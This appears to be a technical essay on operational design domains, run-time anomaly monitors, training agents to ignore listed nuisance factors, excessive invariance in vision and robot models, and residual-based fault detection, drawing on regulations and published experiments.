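Road vehicles already face binding rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set requirements for fully automated vehicles, including how they drive at the boundaries of their ODD. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. These require manufacturers to show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human driver and to monitor its performance on the road. The law firm Sidley notes that the draft regulations emphasised defining the ODD and required a *safety case*, an organised argument that the manufacturer has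 identified the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope. But GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a shared taxonomy for describing ODDs among the matters that the original texts did not address, so manufacturers may state their limits in terms that are hard to compare.

In March the EU had extended its 2022 regulation with detailed rules for cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps their speed at 30 km/h and requires a check against the ODD before the system can start or hand back control. The manufacturer also has to specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, which amounts to declaring how small something has to be before the car may miss it. Tests then place an object of that size in difficult spots, some of which combine difficulties,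 such as a ramp just behind a curve.

One clause lets the car continue without a safe stop if it only appears to leave its ODD, for instance because its position reading is briefly wrong, and a further check confirms that it is still inside. The operating manual must also include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD.

Aviation has moved more slowly. EASA opened its first consultation on AI rules in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). In June 2026 it published a draft of further technical guidance, which covers reinforcement learning for the first time, and took comments until August (EASA, 2026). These are all proposals, so a developer who defines an ODD for an aircraft component is still working from guidance rather than settled rules.

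### Factors nobody listed

Every such list leaves something out. Suppose a delivery arrives damp after a night in an open truck. The lighting and the boxes' mass, size and position are all in range, so a monitor that checks only the listed properties would raise no alarm. But the suction cup can't seal properly on damp cardboard, and boxes start to fall.

Gaps like this are to be expected. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions in which a system has to work. Engineers can list limits on speed, position and weather, but not everything that might appear in a camera image.

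UNECE accepts in its driver assistance regulation that a system may fail to recognise some environmental conditions, and expects the driver to remain in control. A driverless car or an unattended robot has no person ready to take over. If its designers use a table to specify which changes are small, they also need a rule for factors the table doesn't list. Without that rule, they would be treating every unlisted factor as safe to ignore.

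A reasonable rule for changes that aren't in the table would be to log anything that looks unlike the training data while the robot still works, and to report it if the robot starts to fail. Somebody then has to read the log so that the designers can improve the table. If the log is full of purple boxes that the robot lifts without trouble, they can add colour to the factors to ignore. If it shows damp boxes and failed lifts, they can add a moisture limit, test it and perhaps install a sensor. This rule requires a way to detect changes that aren't yet in the table.

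### Stated conditions, training data and errors

Designers can draw the line between small changes and anomalies in three ways. They can use the stated conditions and flag anything outside the ODD. They can use the training data and flag anything out-of-distribution (OOD). Or they can use the model's mistakes and flag anything *out-of-model-scope* (OMS), meaning an input on which this particular model is wrong or unreliable. The box robot example shows how these three criteria can classify the same input differently.

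| Line drawn by | An example it would flag | An example it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions (ODD) | A 13 kg box that the robot lifts safely | A damp box, if nobody listed moisture |
| Training data (OOD) | A purple box that the robot lifts safely | An ordinary brown box whose edge the robot misjudges |
| The model's errors (OMS) | The brown box whose edge the robot misjudges | A water-stained box that the robot lifts safely |

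The idea of a model's scope comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Let f(x) be the model's answer to input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The scope of the model is then

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

and an ideal monitor rejects every input outside D_f and accepts every input inside it. A different model has a different scope, even if it learned from the same data.

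Guérin and colleagues argue that the boundary of the training distribution is much vaguer than it sounds. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured a standard image classifier's accuracy at each step.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0.804 | 19.6% |
| 3 | 0.552 | 44.8% |
| 4 | 0.379 | 62.1% |

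The curve has no obvious break to mark the factor at which the change stops being small. If the designers treat factor 2 as an anomaly, the classifier would have got about 80% of the rejected images right, but if they treat it as small, they accept about three times as many errors as before. Even at factor 4, the classifier is right far more often than the 10% it would achieve by guessing among ten classes.

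One definition that Guérin and colleagues consider calls a set of images OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses. If the user requires 90%, changes stop being small somewhere between factors 1 and 2. If 75% is enough, the limit is between 2 and 3, and if 50% is enough, it is between 3 and 4. The experiment measures the accuracy at each setting, but the required accuracy depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is much less for misfiling a holiday photo than for dropping a box on someone's foot.

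This definition applies to sets of images, not single ones. The classifier got some of the original images wrong and some of the brightest ones right, so a limit on brightness can't separate its successes from its failures.

Guérin and colleagues tested how well a perfect OOD detector would catch a model's errors. They paired each of three collections of normal images with nine kinds of unusual images: three with new kinds of object, three with alterations (brightening, blurring or pixelation), and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes meant to fool the model. Using two network designs for each pairing gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were normal, so they could simulate a detector that never confused the two groups.

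Even this perfect detector missed errors, because the models also misclassified some normal images. It did best with new kinds of object, but still missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios. It missed more with altered images and attacks, and there it also rejected many images that the models had classified correctly. The researchers then compared six real monitors in all 54 scenarios and found that the ranking depended on whether the monitors had to detect unusual images or errors. The monitor that wins an OOD benchmark may therefore not be the one that catches the most errors.

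Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. That is enough for a classifier whose only job is to give correct answers, but not for a deployed agent. The car steers correctly past the forest fire, so the smoke is within its model's scope, and a perfect OMS monitor would raise no alarm. The same is true of the leaking roof above the stained boxes. Catching these cases requires a boundary based on what people want to know, and of the three, only the stated conditions can express that directly.

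An OMS monitor also has to estimate from other signs whether the model is wrong, because nobody knows the correct answer during operation. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, look for such signs inside a network that locates the corners of a runway in a camera image. They break the network's internal representation down into 512 recurring patterns. The training images come from a flight simulator and three satellite-image services, which show the same kind of scene in different visual styles. Patterns that occur about equally often in all four sources count as content, such as runway edges, and the rest count as style, such as a colour palette. The network draws about 82% of its answer from content patterns.

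Their monitor accepts an image only if enough of the useful patterns are present. With 34 of the 512 patterns, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 at telling images that contained the runway from images cropped to leave it out. Spotting an image where the runway is present but the network puts it in the wrong place would be harder. The method also relies on human judgement about which changes are small. The researchers treated the four sources as versions of the same scene, and so assumed that the visual differences between them were irrelevant. They also drew the line between content and style at the median, so half of the patterns count as style by construction.

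### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues ran all three kinds of monitor on a similar task, in which a model has to draw a box around the runway in an image taken during landing. They began with an ODD that required a single, fully visible and properly marked runway, clear daylight, no fog or rain, and an aircraft inside a "landing cone". The cone is a real tolerance table:

| Quantity | Allowed range |
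|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the path | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Sideways angle of the path | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

Dario and colleagues checked the public training images against the cone and found only 7,868 of 12,212, or about 64%, inside it. Training data drawn from the full set would have covered far more than the model's stated conditions. They removed the images outside the cone before training.

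The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the cone. The OOD monitor calculated four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges) and rejected the image if any was extreme compared with the training set. The OMS monitor examined the model's internal features and rejected a detection if these features lay outside the ranges found in correct detections. The researchers tested the monitors on 2,212 new images of 79 other runways. They counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or marked something else as a runway. Without a monitor, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

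The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all test images. The last two follow from them by simple arithmetic.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Share of errors caught | Share of images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20.5% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19.1% |
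| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 10.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 40.8% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. But the last two columns show that the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance on these images, since a monitor that rejected images at random would catch the same share of errors as the share of images it rejected. Only the OMS monitor was clearly better, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting about 11% of the images. All three together caught about half of the errors, but the model had got three out of four of the rejected images right. The researchers consider this rate of false rejections too high for safety-critical use.

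The model was wrong on about 22% of the images outside the cone and about 20% of those inside it, so the cone is a poor guide to where this model fails. That is not a reason to dismiss the ODD monitor, because it is meant to enforce the stated conditions, not to predict errors.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same images with fog, noise, two kinds of blur and extra brightness, each at three strengths. The ODD excluded fog, but the ODD monitor couldn't check for it because the data included no record of the weather. A condition in the ODD gives no protection at run time if no sensor measures it, so the other two monitors had to detect the fog. In the thickest fog, the OOD monitor caught nearly all of the model's errors, but it also rejected almost all of the images that the model got right, which made up about two thirds of the total.

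Other results also show that the measured size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect. The weakest noise raised the model's error rate from 20% to 32%, and the OOD monitor rejected practically every image. A medium "frosted" blur raised the error rate more, to 39%, but the monitor rejected only 19% of the images, about as many as it did with unaltered images, presumably because the blur changed the four image properties very little.

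The OMS monitor did poorly on the degraded images. Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. This may be because the monitor examines the features behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when the model finds no runway. Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove obviously degraded images, then using the OMS monitor for finer judgements.

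These monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones might do much better, but no monitor can correct the model's errors inside the cone. If a model is wrong on a fifth of the images taken under conditions its makers have declared normal, they can narrow the limits until it performs acceptably, or keep the limits and train it to perform acceptably within them.

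## Training the agent to ignore the listed changes

Narrowing an agent's limits makes it less useful, so it's worth trying training first. For the box robot, that means training it to work equally well across everything in the "ignore" column of its tolerance table. The three main methods differ in what determines which information the agent can do without. If engineers vary the simulator, it depends on the ranges they choose. If they alter the agent's inputs, it depends on which alterations they list. They can also let the reward determine it.

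### Varying the simulator

In *domain randomization*, a program draws new conditions for each simulated run. Before each pick, it might give the box a mass between 1 and 10 kg and set the lights between 200 and 1,000 lux. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters θ to maximise the average result,

E[J(π_θ; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p,

where ξ is one set of conditions, p is the distribution the engineers chose, and J is the total reward that the policy π_θ can expect under those conditions. In an early success from 2017, described in *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

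Under the formula, the policy benefits from tracking a factor only if doing so raises the average reward, but nothing requires it to ignore the others. Tracking the lighting probably doesn't raise the reward, while tracking mass can, because the best way to lift a box depends on its mass. A policy with a memory can work out such properties as it acts, as OpenAI's robot hand did with the size of its cube. A policy that can neither sense nor remember the mass has to lift every box the same way, probably slowly.

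Wide ranges can make an agent overcautious. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.345 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.265 m/s with wide ones and 0.201 m/s with the researchers' chosen setting. One way to choose the ranges is to start narrow and widen each one whenever the policy performs well enough. But *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range that includes the true value can still be of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value.

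*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of settings can "teach the wrong invariances". Suppose the simulator draws each box's mass independently of its size, although bigger boxes in the warehouse tend to be heavier. The robot then learns to ignore size as a clue to mass, and it has no reason to notice when a large box is suspiciously light.

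*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that varying camera position and table height helped robot policies more than varying background, lighting or clutter, though varying all five worked best. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same method to language agents that use software tools, with noisy text in place of sensor noise and failed calls in place of faulty motors.

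### Altering the inputs

*Data augmentation* doesn't need a simulator. Engineers take a recorded image, shift it by a few pixels or change its colours, and train the policy to respond to the altered copy as it would to the original. A related method, *contrastive learning*, applies to the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers. Engineers train it to produce similar numbers for two altered copies of the same image and different numbers for different images.

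The agent learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, whether or not it matters. If the makers of the box robot vary the colours, the robot will be worse at telling a dry box from a damp one, because damp cardboard is darker. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, describe this kind of augmentation as a form of domain knowledge, because somebody has to know beforehand that the alteration is harmless. Editing images also can't prepare a robot for a change in dynamics, such as a heavier box.

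### Counting states as equal

The third approach derives the list of irrelevant factors from the reward. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same immediate reward in both, and leads with the same probabilities to next states that are themselves bisimilar. Exact equality is too strict for most real problems, because a tiny difference in reward would break it. Researchers therefore use a distance between states s and t:

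d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ (1 − c) · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ].

R is the immediate reward, P is the distribution of next states, and c, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, with d as the distance the earth travels. The definition refers to itself, but it has a single solution because c is less than 1.

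Take two highway states that are identical except that a forest is burning on a distant hill in one of them. Assume that the fire keeps burning and never affects the road. If the car earns reward only for progress, every action earns the same in both states, so the first term is zero. Whatever the car does next, it ends up in one of two states that again differ only in the fire. Let D be the largest distance between any two such states. Then

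D ≤ (1 − c) · 0 + c · D = cD,

which is possible only if D = 0. By this measure, the burning hill and the green one are the same state.

Now give the car a "report" action. The first time the car uses it, it earns 1 point if there is a fire and nothing if there isn't, and later reports earn nothing. With c = 0.9, there are two cases to compare:

- If the car reports, the rewards differ by 1. Afterwards the fire no longer affects any reward, so the total is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.
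- If the car just drives on, the rewards are the same and the two next states are still D apart, so the total is 0.9 × D.

The distance is the larger of the two, so D = 0.1. A representation that preserves these distances has to keep the two states slightly apart. If reporting a fire earned 100 points, the distance would be 10.

Zhang, McAllister and their coauthors turned this idea into a training method called Deep Bisimulation for Control:

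1. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the policy chooses its actions from that list.
2. The program takes pairs of recorded moments. For each pair, it adds the difference in reward to the discounted distance between the predicted next encodings.
3. It adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the two encodings matches this sum.
4. It also updates the policy and the model that makes the predictions, then collects more experience and repeats.

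On a simulated highway, the encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. But the method uses the rewards for actions the policy took, rather than the maximum over all actions. If the car never tries reporting a fire during training, it gets the same reward with and without one, and the encoder can merge the two states even though the designers rewarded reports. Rewarding reports therefore works only if the car also tries reporting often enough.

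*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) describes the ideal representation as one that contains what the policy needs to maximise reward "and little else". It also identifies a weakness in Deep Bisimulation for Control, whose encodings can grow without limit unless constrained.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, compared a newer method, VIBES, with many others on six simulated control tasks. Videos played in the background, the robot's colours changed and the camera moved. These are some of the average scores, out of a possible 1,000:

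| Method | How it treats irrelevant detail | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Learns to reconstruct the whole image | 277 |
| QT-Opt with DrQ | Image alterations | 265 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | Image alterations | 343 |
| CURL | Image alterations and contrastive learning | 391 |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | Bisimulation | 68 |
| HRSSM | Bisimulation | 599 |
| VIBES | Bisimulation | 701 |

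Methods based on bisimulation ranked both first and last, so the principle alone doesn't guarantee a good result. VIBES trains its representation to predict the reward and its own next value. This training favors keeping relevant details but doesn't penalize keeping others. The representation drops details because its capacity is limited, so what gets lost also depends on that capacity, a design choice unrelated to the tolerance table.

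Freed and colleagues also tested whether their encoder ignored the background. They had a robot arm lift a cube in front of 88 indoor scenes, then looked up each image's five nearest neighbours in the representation, leaving out images from the same run. With VIBES, 8.0% of the neighbours had the same background, compared with 40.9% for DreamerV3. An encoder that ignored the background completely would get about 1.1%. Yet the two methods did not differ significantly in task performance. DreamerV3 used about three times as many learned parameters, but it is another example of robustness without invariance. This helps anyone who wants to build a detector from the agent's features.

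In another task, where an arm has to reach a target, the encoder also grouped together scenes that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target together. This makes sense, because the best movements are the same. But nobody had listed orientation as a nuisance factor, and if a cable caught the arm at one particular angle, the representation would make the pattern hard to spot. Freed and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that information useless for one reward may be essential for another, so the encoder has to learn again when the reward changes.

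### Too sensitive and too invariant

A trained model can respond wrongly to a changed input in two opposite ways. It can change its answer when the input's meaning hasn't changed, like a robot that misjudges a box because of a speck of dust on the lens. Most research on adversarial attacks concerns this failure. The model can also keep its answer when the meaning has changed, like a robot that treats a burst box as if it were sealed. If x′ is the changed version of input x, f(x) is the model's answer, and O(x) is the answer a person would give, the first failure is f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x), and the second is f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

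Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the second failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built image classifiers that can be run backwards to recover an image exactly from the network's final numbers. Some of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the others. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from a second and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but produced exactly the same scores as the first. This worked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A similar attack on an ordinary network also worked, although the scores matched only approximately.

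They traced much of the problem to the usual way of training classifiers, which rewards the right answer but doesn't require the network to use all the evidence for it. To show this, they added one pixel to each training digit, in a position that indicated the digit's class. A standard network made no errors in training, but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits without the pixel. When they used background textures to indicate the class instead and shuffled them for the test, the error rate was 87.8%. The networks had learned to ignore the shape of the digit, much as the CoinRun agent ignored the coin.

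A modified training method penalised the network for leaving information about the class in the numbers it ignored. In the reversible network, this cut the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. That's a substantial improvement, but the network still classifies digits poorly.

### The cost of robustness to small changes

None of these networks was trained specifically to resist small changes. Such training can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why with the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. This classifier is useless, but it is perfectly robust because no change to the input can alter its answer.

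Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) measured the effect in real models. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then changed the original digit to look more like that image. In one version they changed as few pixels as possible, typically about 25 of the 784. In another they could change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). They also altered 50 digits by hand.

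Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 55% of the images with few changed pixels. With the 0.4 limit, they did so for 37% of the automatically made images and 88% of the handmade ones. The researchers tested the models on images whose meaning had changed. When only a few pixels had changed, an ordinary network gave the same label as people 80% of the time, while the three models most robust to such changes did so only 27% to 47% of the time. With the 0.4 limit, the figures were 51% for the ordinary network and 8% to 27% for five robust models. Each sample was only a few dozen digits, but the gaps are large.

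One model came with a mathematical proof that it would give the original label for at least 87% of test digits, however anyone changed the pixels within the 0.4 limit. On the 100 automatic images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the handmade images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among ten digits. The proof was still correct, because it guaranteed the original label even where the changes had made that label wrong.

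Tramèr and colleagues think such models do so well in ordinary tests because MNIST is too tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it still works when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. This clue would probably be much weaker in a messier collection of digits.

### Why a limit on pixels is the wrong limit

Pixel distance doesn't measure how much an image's meaning has changed. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moves a photograph by a distance of 19, but random noise of the same size is almost invisible. No single limit on the changes a classifier should ignore handles both correctly. If engineers set the limit below 19, the classifier may still overreact to the noise, and if they set it above 19, they are training it to call the pineapple a goldfinch. The same problem arises whenever the important object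 is small, because covering it up changes few pixels.

A better distance measure would solve this in principle, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. If a distance measure always put images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings, you could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

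Engineers can instead name the changes they want the model to ignore, as in the tolerance table. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training against a model of natural variation rather than every change of a given size. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to describe changes in colour, style, texture or background, then calculates how far each can go before the model's answer changes. In one example, making a picture of a samosa "round" changes the model's answer to gyoza. A person still has to look at such examples to judge whether the method really varied roundness.

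Listing harmless changes for the agent to ignore helps only partly. When Tramèr and colleagues added small shifts and rotations to their robustness training, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than a network with no such training.

### Current vision models

MNIST is a very simple test, but the problem also occurs in modern networks that handle more complex images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. The small colour images in CIFAR-10 consist of 3,072 numbers each. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that a standard network confidently calls cats vary in about 3,060, and many of them look like noise to a person. CLIP, a widely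 used model that matches images to text, had the same problem. The images it matched to a string of gibberish varied in as many independent ways as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, though even the best were far from human perception. This seems to contradict Tramèr and colleagues, who found that robust models were more invariant. Both results may be right, because Salvatore and colleagues looked at all possible images, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked at images close to real ones. Robustness training could stop a network from labeling noise as a cat and still make it too likely to keep the same label when a real picture changes.

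*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for changes a network ignores. It looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at a chosen stage of processing, while keeping the response of a particular output nearly the same. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising it at later stages mostly changed texture and pose.

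They then asked 25 people, as well as other networks, to identify the objects. With pixel changes, the images from an adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from a standard one. At deeper stages, the robust network's images became less recognisable and the standard network's became more recognisable, so this advantage shrank. Robustness to pixel changes therefore doesn't ensure that a network ignores the same higher-level differences that people do.

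### Robots that reach for the old place

Many recent robots use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on variants of LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks on which these models succeed more than 90% of the time. A robot told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing picked up a can of soup when the researchers swapped one for the other, and grasped at the air when they removed the bottle. It made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". Zhou and colleagues call this "illusory robustness". The term fits, because the robot would have passed a test that only checked whether it could still pick up the dressing when the instruction was garbled.

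Other studies found similar problems. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), researchers changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, but the robot nearly always carried out the original task. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the camera image or replaced it with another from the same scene, policies no longer moved in clearly different ways for opposite instructions.

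Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, looked more closely at the causes in six models. When they moved the requested object, five of the models almost always reached for the place where it had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the object in 42 of 200 attempts. The researchers then kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. Three models still went to the location from the scene's original task, so the instruction made little difference. The other three went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, although π0.5 did so only in most attempts.

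π0.5 did have information about where the object was. Inside the model, the object's name drew attention to its new position in the image. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the instruction from influencing the movements directly, successful reaches rose from 29 to 64 out of 200, by a stricter count. When they blocked the route through the image instead, there were none. The model was using what the camera showed, but a learned link between the instruction and the old location usually won. Strengthening one route and weakening the other raised its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% in a broader test, without any retraining.

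*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that after choosing the wrong object, a policy could still follow that object when it moved. The policy was therefore using information about position to carry out its choice, though it had ignored that information when choosing.

These robots are more like the network that relied on a single pixel than like Tramèr's robust models. They ignore an object's position because their training examples never required them to use it, not because anyone trained them to ignore it. The studies show that robot policies can be far too invariant, but they don't test whether robustness training makes this worse.

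### A test for over-invariance

Builders can look for such failures before they install an agent. The basic method is to change one important factor that isn't in the tolerance table, keep everything else the same, and check whether the agent's behaviour or representation changes at all. For the box robot, the factor could be damp cardboard:

1. Set up pairs of scenes with the same box, position and lighting, one with the box dry and one with it damp.
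2. Add two comparisons. Repeat the dry scene unchanged, to find out how much the agent varies anyway. Then darken a dry box by about as much as water would, to separate a reaction to dampness from a reaction to any dark patch.
3. Record what the robot does, preferably at an early and specific moment. Zhang and colleagues recorded where each of their six robot models first closed its gripper, which is more informative than whether the whole task succeeded.
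4. Measure how far the representation moves, as a share of the average distance between different scenes. The nearest-neighbour check that Freed and colleagues used is an alternative. If half of the stored scenes contain damp boxes and the encoder ignores dampness, only about half of a damp box's neighbours will be damp.
5. Restore the original conditions and try the next factor.

| Behaviour | Representation | Likely explanation | What to do |
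|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | The change never reached the sensors, or the network discarded it | Check the raw image; if the change isn't visible there, add a sensor |
| No change | Changes | The agent registers the change but doesn't act on it | Decide whether it should act differently |
| Changes | Changes | The agent reacts | Check that the reaction is the right one |
| Changes | No change | The measurement missed the relevant part of the network | Measure at another layer |

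The second row covers both the car that drives correctly past a forest fire and the robot that reaches for an empty spot. The test gives the same result for both, so telling them apart requires knowing what the right action would have been.

A few trials aren't enough to show that an agent ignores a change. If the robot doesn't react in any of 20 independent trials, it could still react up to about 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. With 60 such trials, the limit falls to about 5%.

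The more serious limitation is that builders can test only the factors they think of. A search like the one by Tausani and colleagues could help, because it needs no list of factors and can work from a network's responses alone. They used it on image classifiers, so someone would have to adapt it to a robot's policy. The adapted search would look for scenes that differ as much as possible but produce the same action, and a person would check the results for differences that should have changed the action, such as an open box lid.

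## Building a detector that does not share the agent's blind spots

An open lid that doesn't change how the robot lifts a box can still matter to the warehouse, so the robot needs a detector that registers it. The makers can have this detector read the features that the policy already computes from each image, which adds little computation, or have it read the camera image and the gripper's pressure readings directly.

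A detector can use the policy's features or the raw image, and the tests with the moved coin suggested that each option has a weakness. The features may no longer distinguish an open box from a closed one, and no later processing can restore that difference. The raw image still contains the difference, but it also contains many harmless details that the detector has to ignore without ignoring the anomaly too. In the simplest case, engineers know exactly when this is possible.

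### Two thermometers

Suppose the warehouse has a thermometer at each end. The weather changes both readings, which is harmless, but the makers want to know when a thermometer breaks. Write y for the list of readings, measured as departures from the usual 18 °C. Then

y = E d + F f,

where d is the size of the disturbance to ignore, f is the size of the fault to catch, and E and F list how strongly each affects each reading. The detector multiplies the readings by chosen weights w and adds up the results:

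w y = (wE) d + (wF) f.

Control engineers call this number a *residual*. The weather has no effect on it if wE = 0, and the fault changes it if wF is not 0.

Warm weather raises both readings equally, so E = (1, 1). The weights w = (1, −1) subtract one reading from the other, which gives wE = 1 − 1 = 0. If the first thermometer breaks and reads 3 degrees too high, F = (1, 0) and the residual is 3. But if a heater sticks on and warms both ends equally, F = (1, 1), the same as E, so wF = 0. No other weights help, because any that cancel the weather also cancel the heater.

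In general, suitable weights exist exactly when F lies outside the span of E, meaning that no combination of disturbances could produce the same readings as the fault. If F = Ea for some combination a, then any weights w that cancel the disturbances also cancel the fault, because wF = (wE)a = 0. Otherwise, subtracting from F the combination closest to it leaves a remainder perpendicular to every column of E. Using that remainder as w cancels the disturbances and still responds to the fault.

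A third thermometer outside the building solves the heater problem. The weather now has E = (1, 1, 1) and the heater has F = (1, 1, 0), so the weights (1, 0, −1), indoors minus outdoors, cancel the weather and keep the heater. The limits in a tolerance table can also help. The residual must cancel weather of any size, but no weather heats a warehouse to 70 °C, so a reading of 70 °C reveals a fire even though fire and weather affect the two indoor thermometers alike.

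Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, gives the same kind of condition for machines whose readings also depend on what happened earlier. The condition usually holds if there are more measurements than disturbances, so ignoring more disturbances tends to require more sensors. Random noise sets the smallest fault that the detector can catch. If two thermometers are each accurate to within 0.2 degrees, their readings can differ by up to 0.4 degrees when nothing is wrong. A threshold of 0.4 avoids false alarms, but only an error above 0.8 degrees is certain to exceed it. Designers who can't cancel every disturbance can treat some as noise and try to keep their effect small.

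Canceling a disturbance confined to one sensor loses more information. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) points out that a residual can do this only by leaving out that sensor. A detector that had to ignore anything that happened to the robot's camera could not use the camera.

These methods are old. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) credits a classic one, the parity space method, to a 1976 paper by Willsky. The methods work because engineers can write down E and F for a heating system or an aircraft, but nobody can do that for a warehouse seen through a camera.

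### Features learned for another task

A camera image is also a list of measurements. A trained network combines these measurements into features, but training selects the combinations for how well they serve the task, rather than how well they reveal faults.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, demonstrated this with a classifier trained on only three classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They then tested whether its features could reveal that a picture of a dog was something new. The score was the *Mahalanobis distance*,

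(z − μ) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)ᵀ,

where z is the image's features, μ is the average for the nearest class, and Σ records how much normal features vary in each direction. Dividing by Σ means that a departure counts for less in a direction where normal images already vary a lot. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. Whatever separates a cat from a truck presumably separates a dog from a truck as well, so the classifier never had to learn the difference between cats and dogs.

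A low score could also mean that the features contain the difference but the distance formula doesn't use it. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images, taken from ImageNet, and unfamiliar ones. The builders of a real detector normally couldn't do this. Li and colleagues attributed the remaining error to the features. On the hardest test set, that error was over 5% even for the largest network, which had been trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

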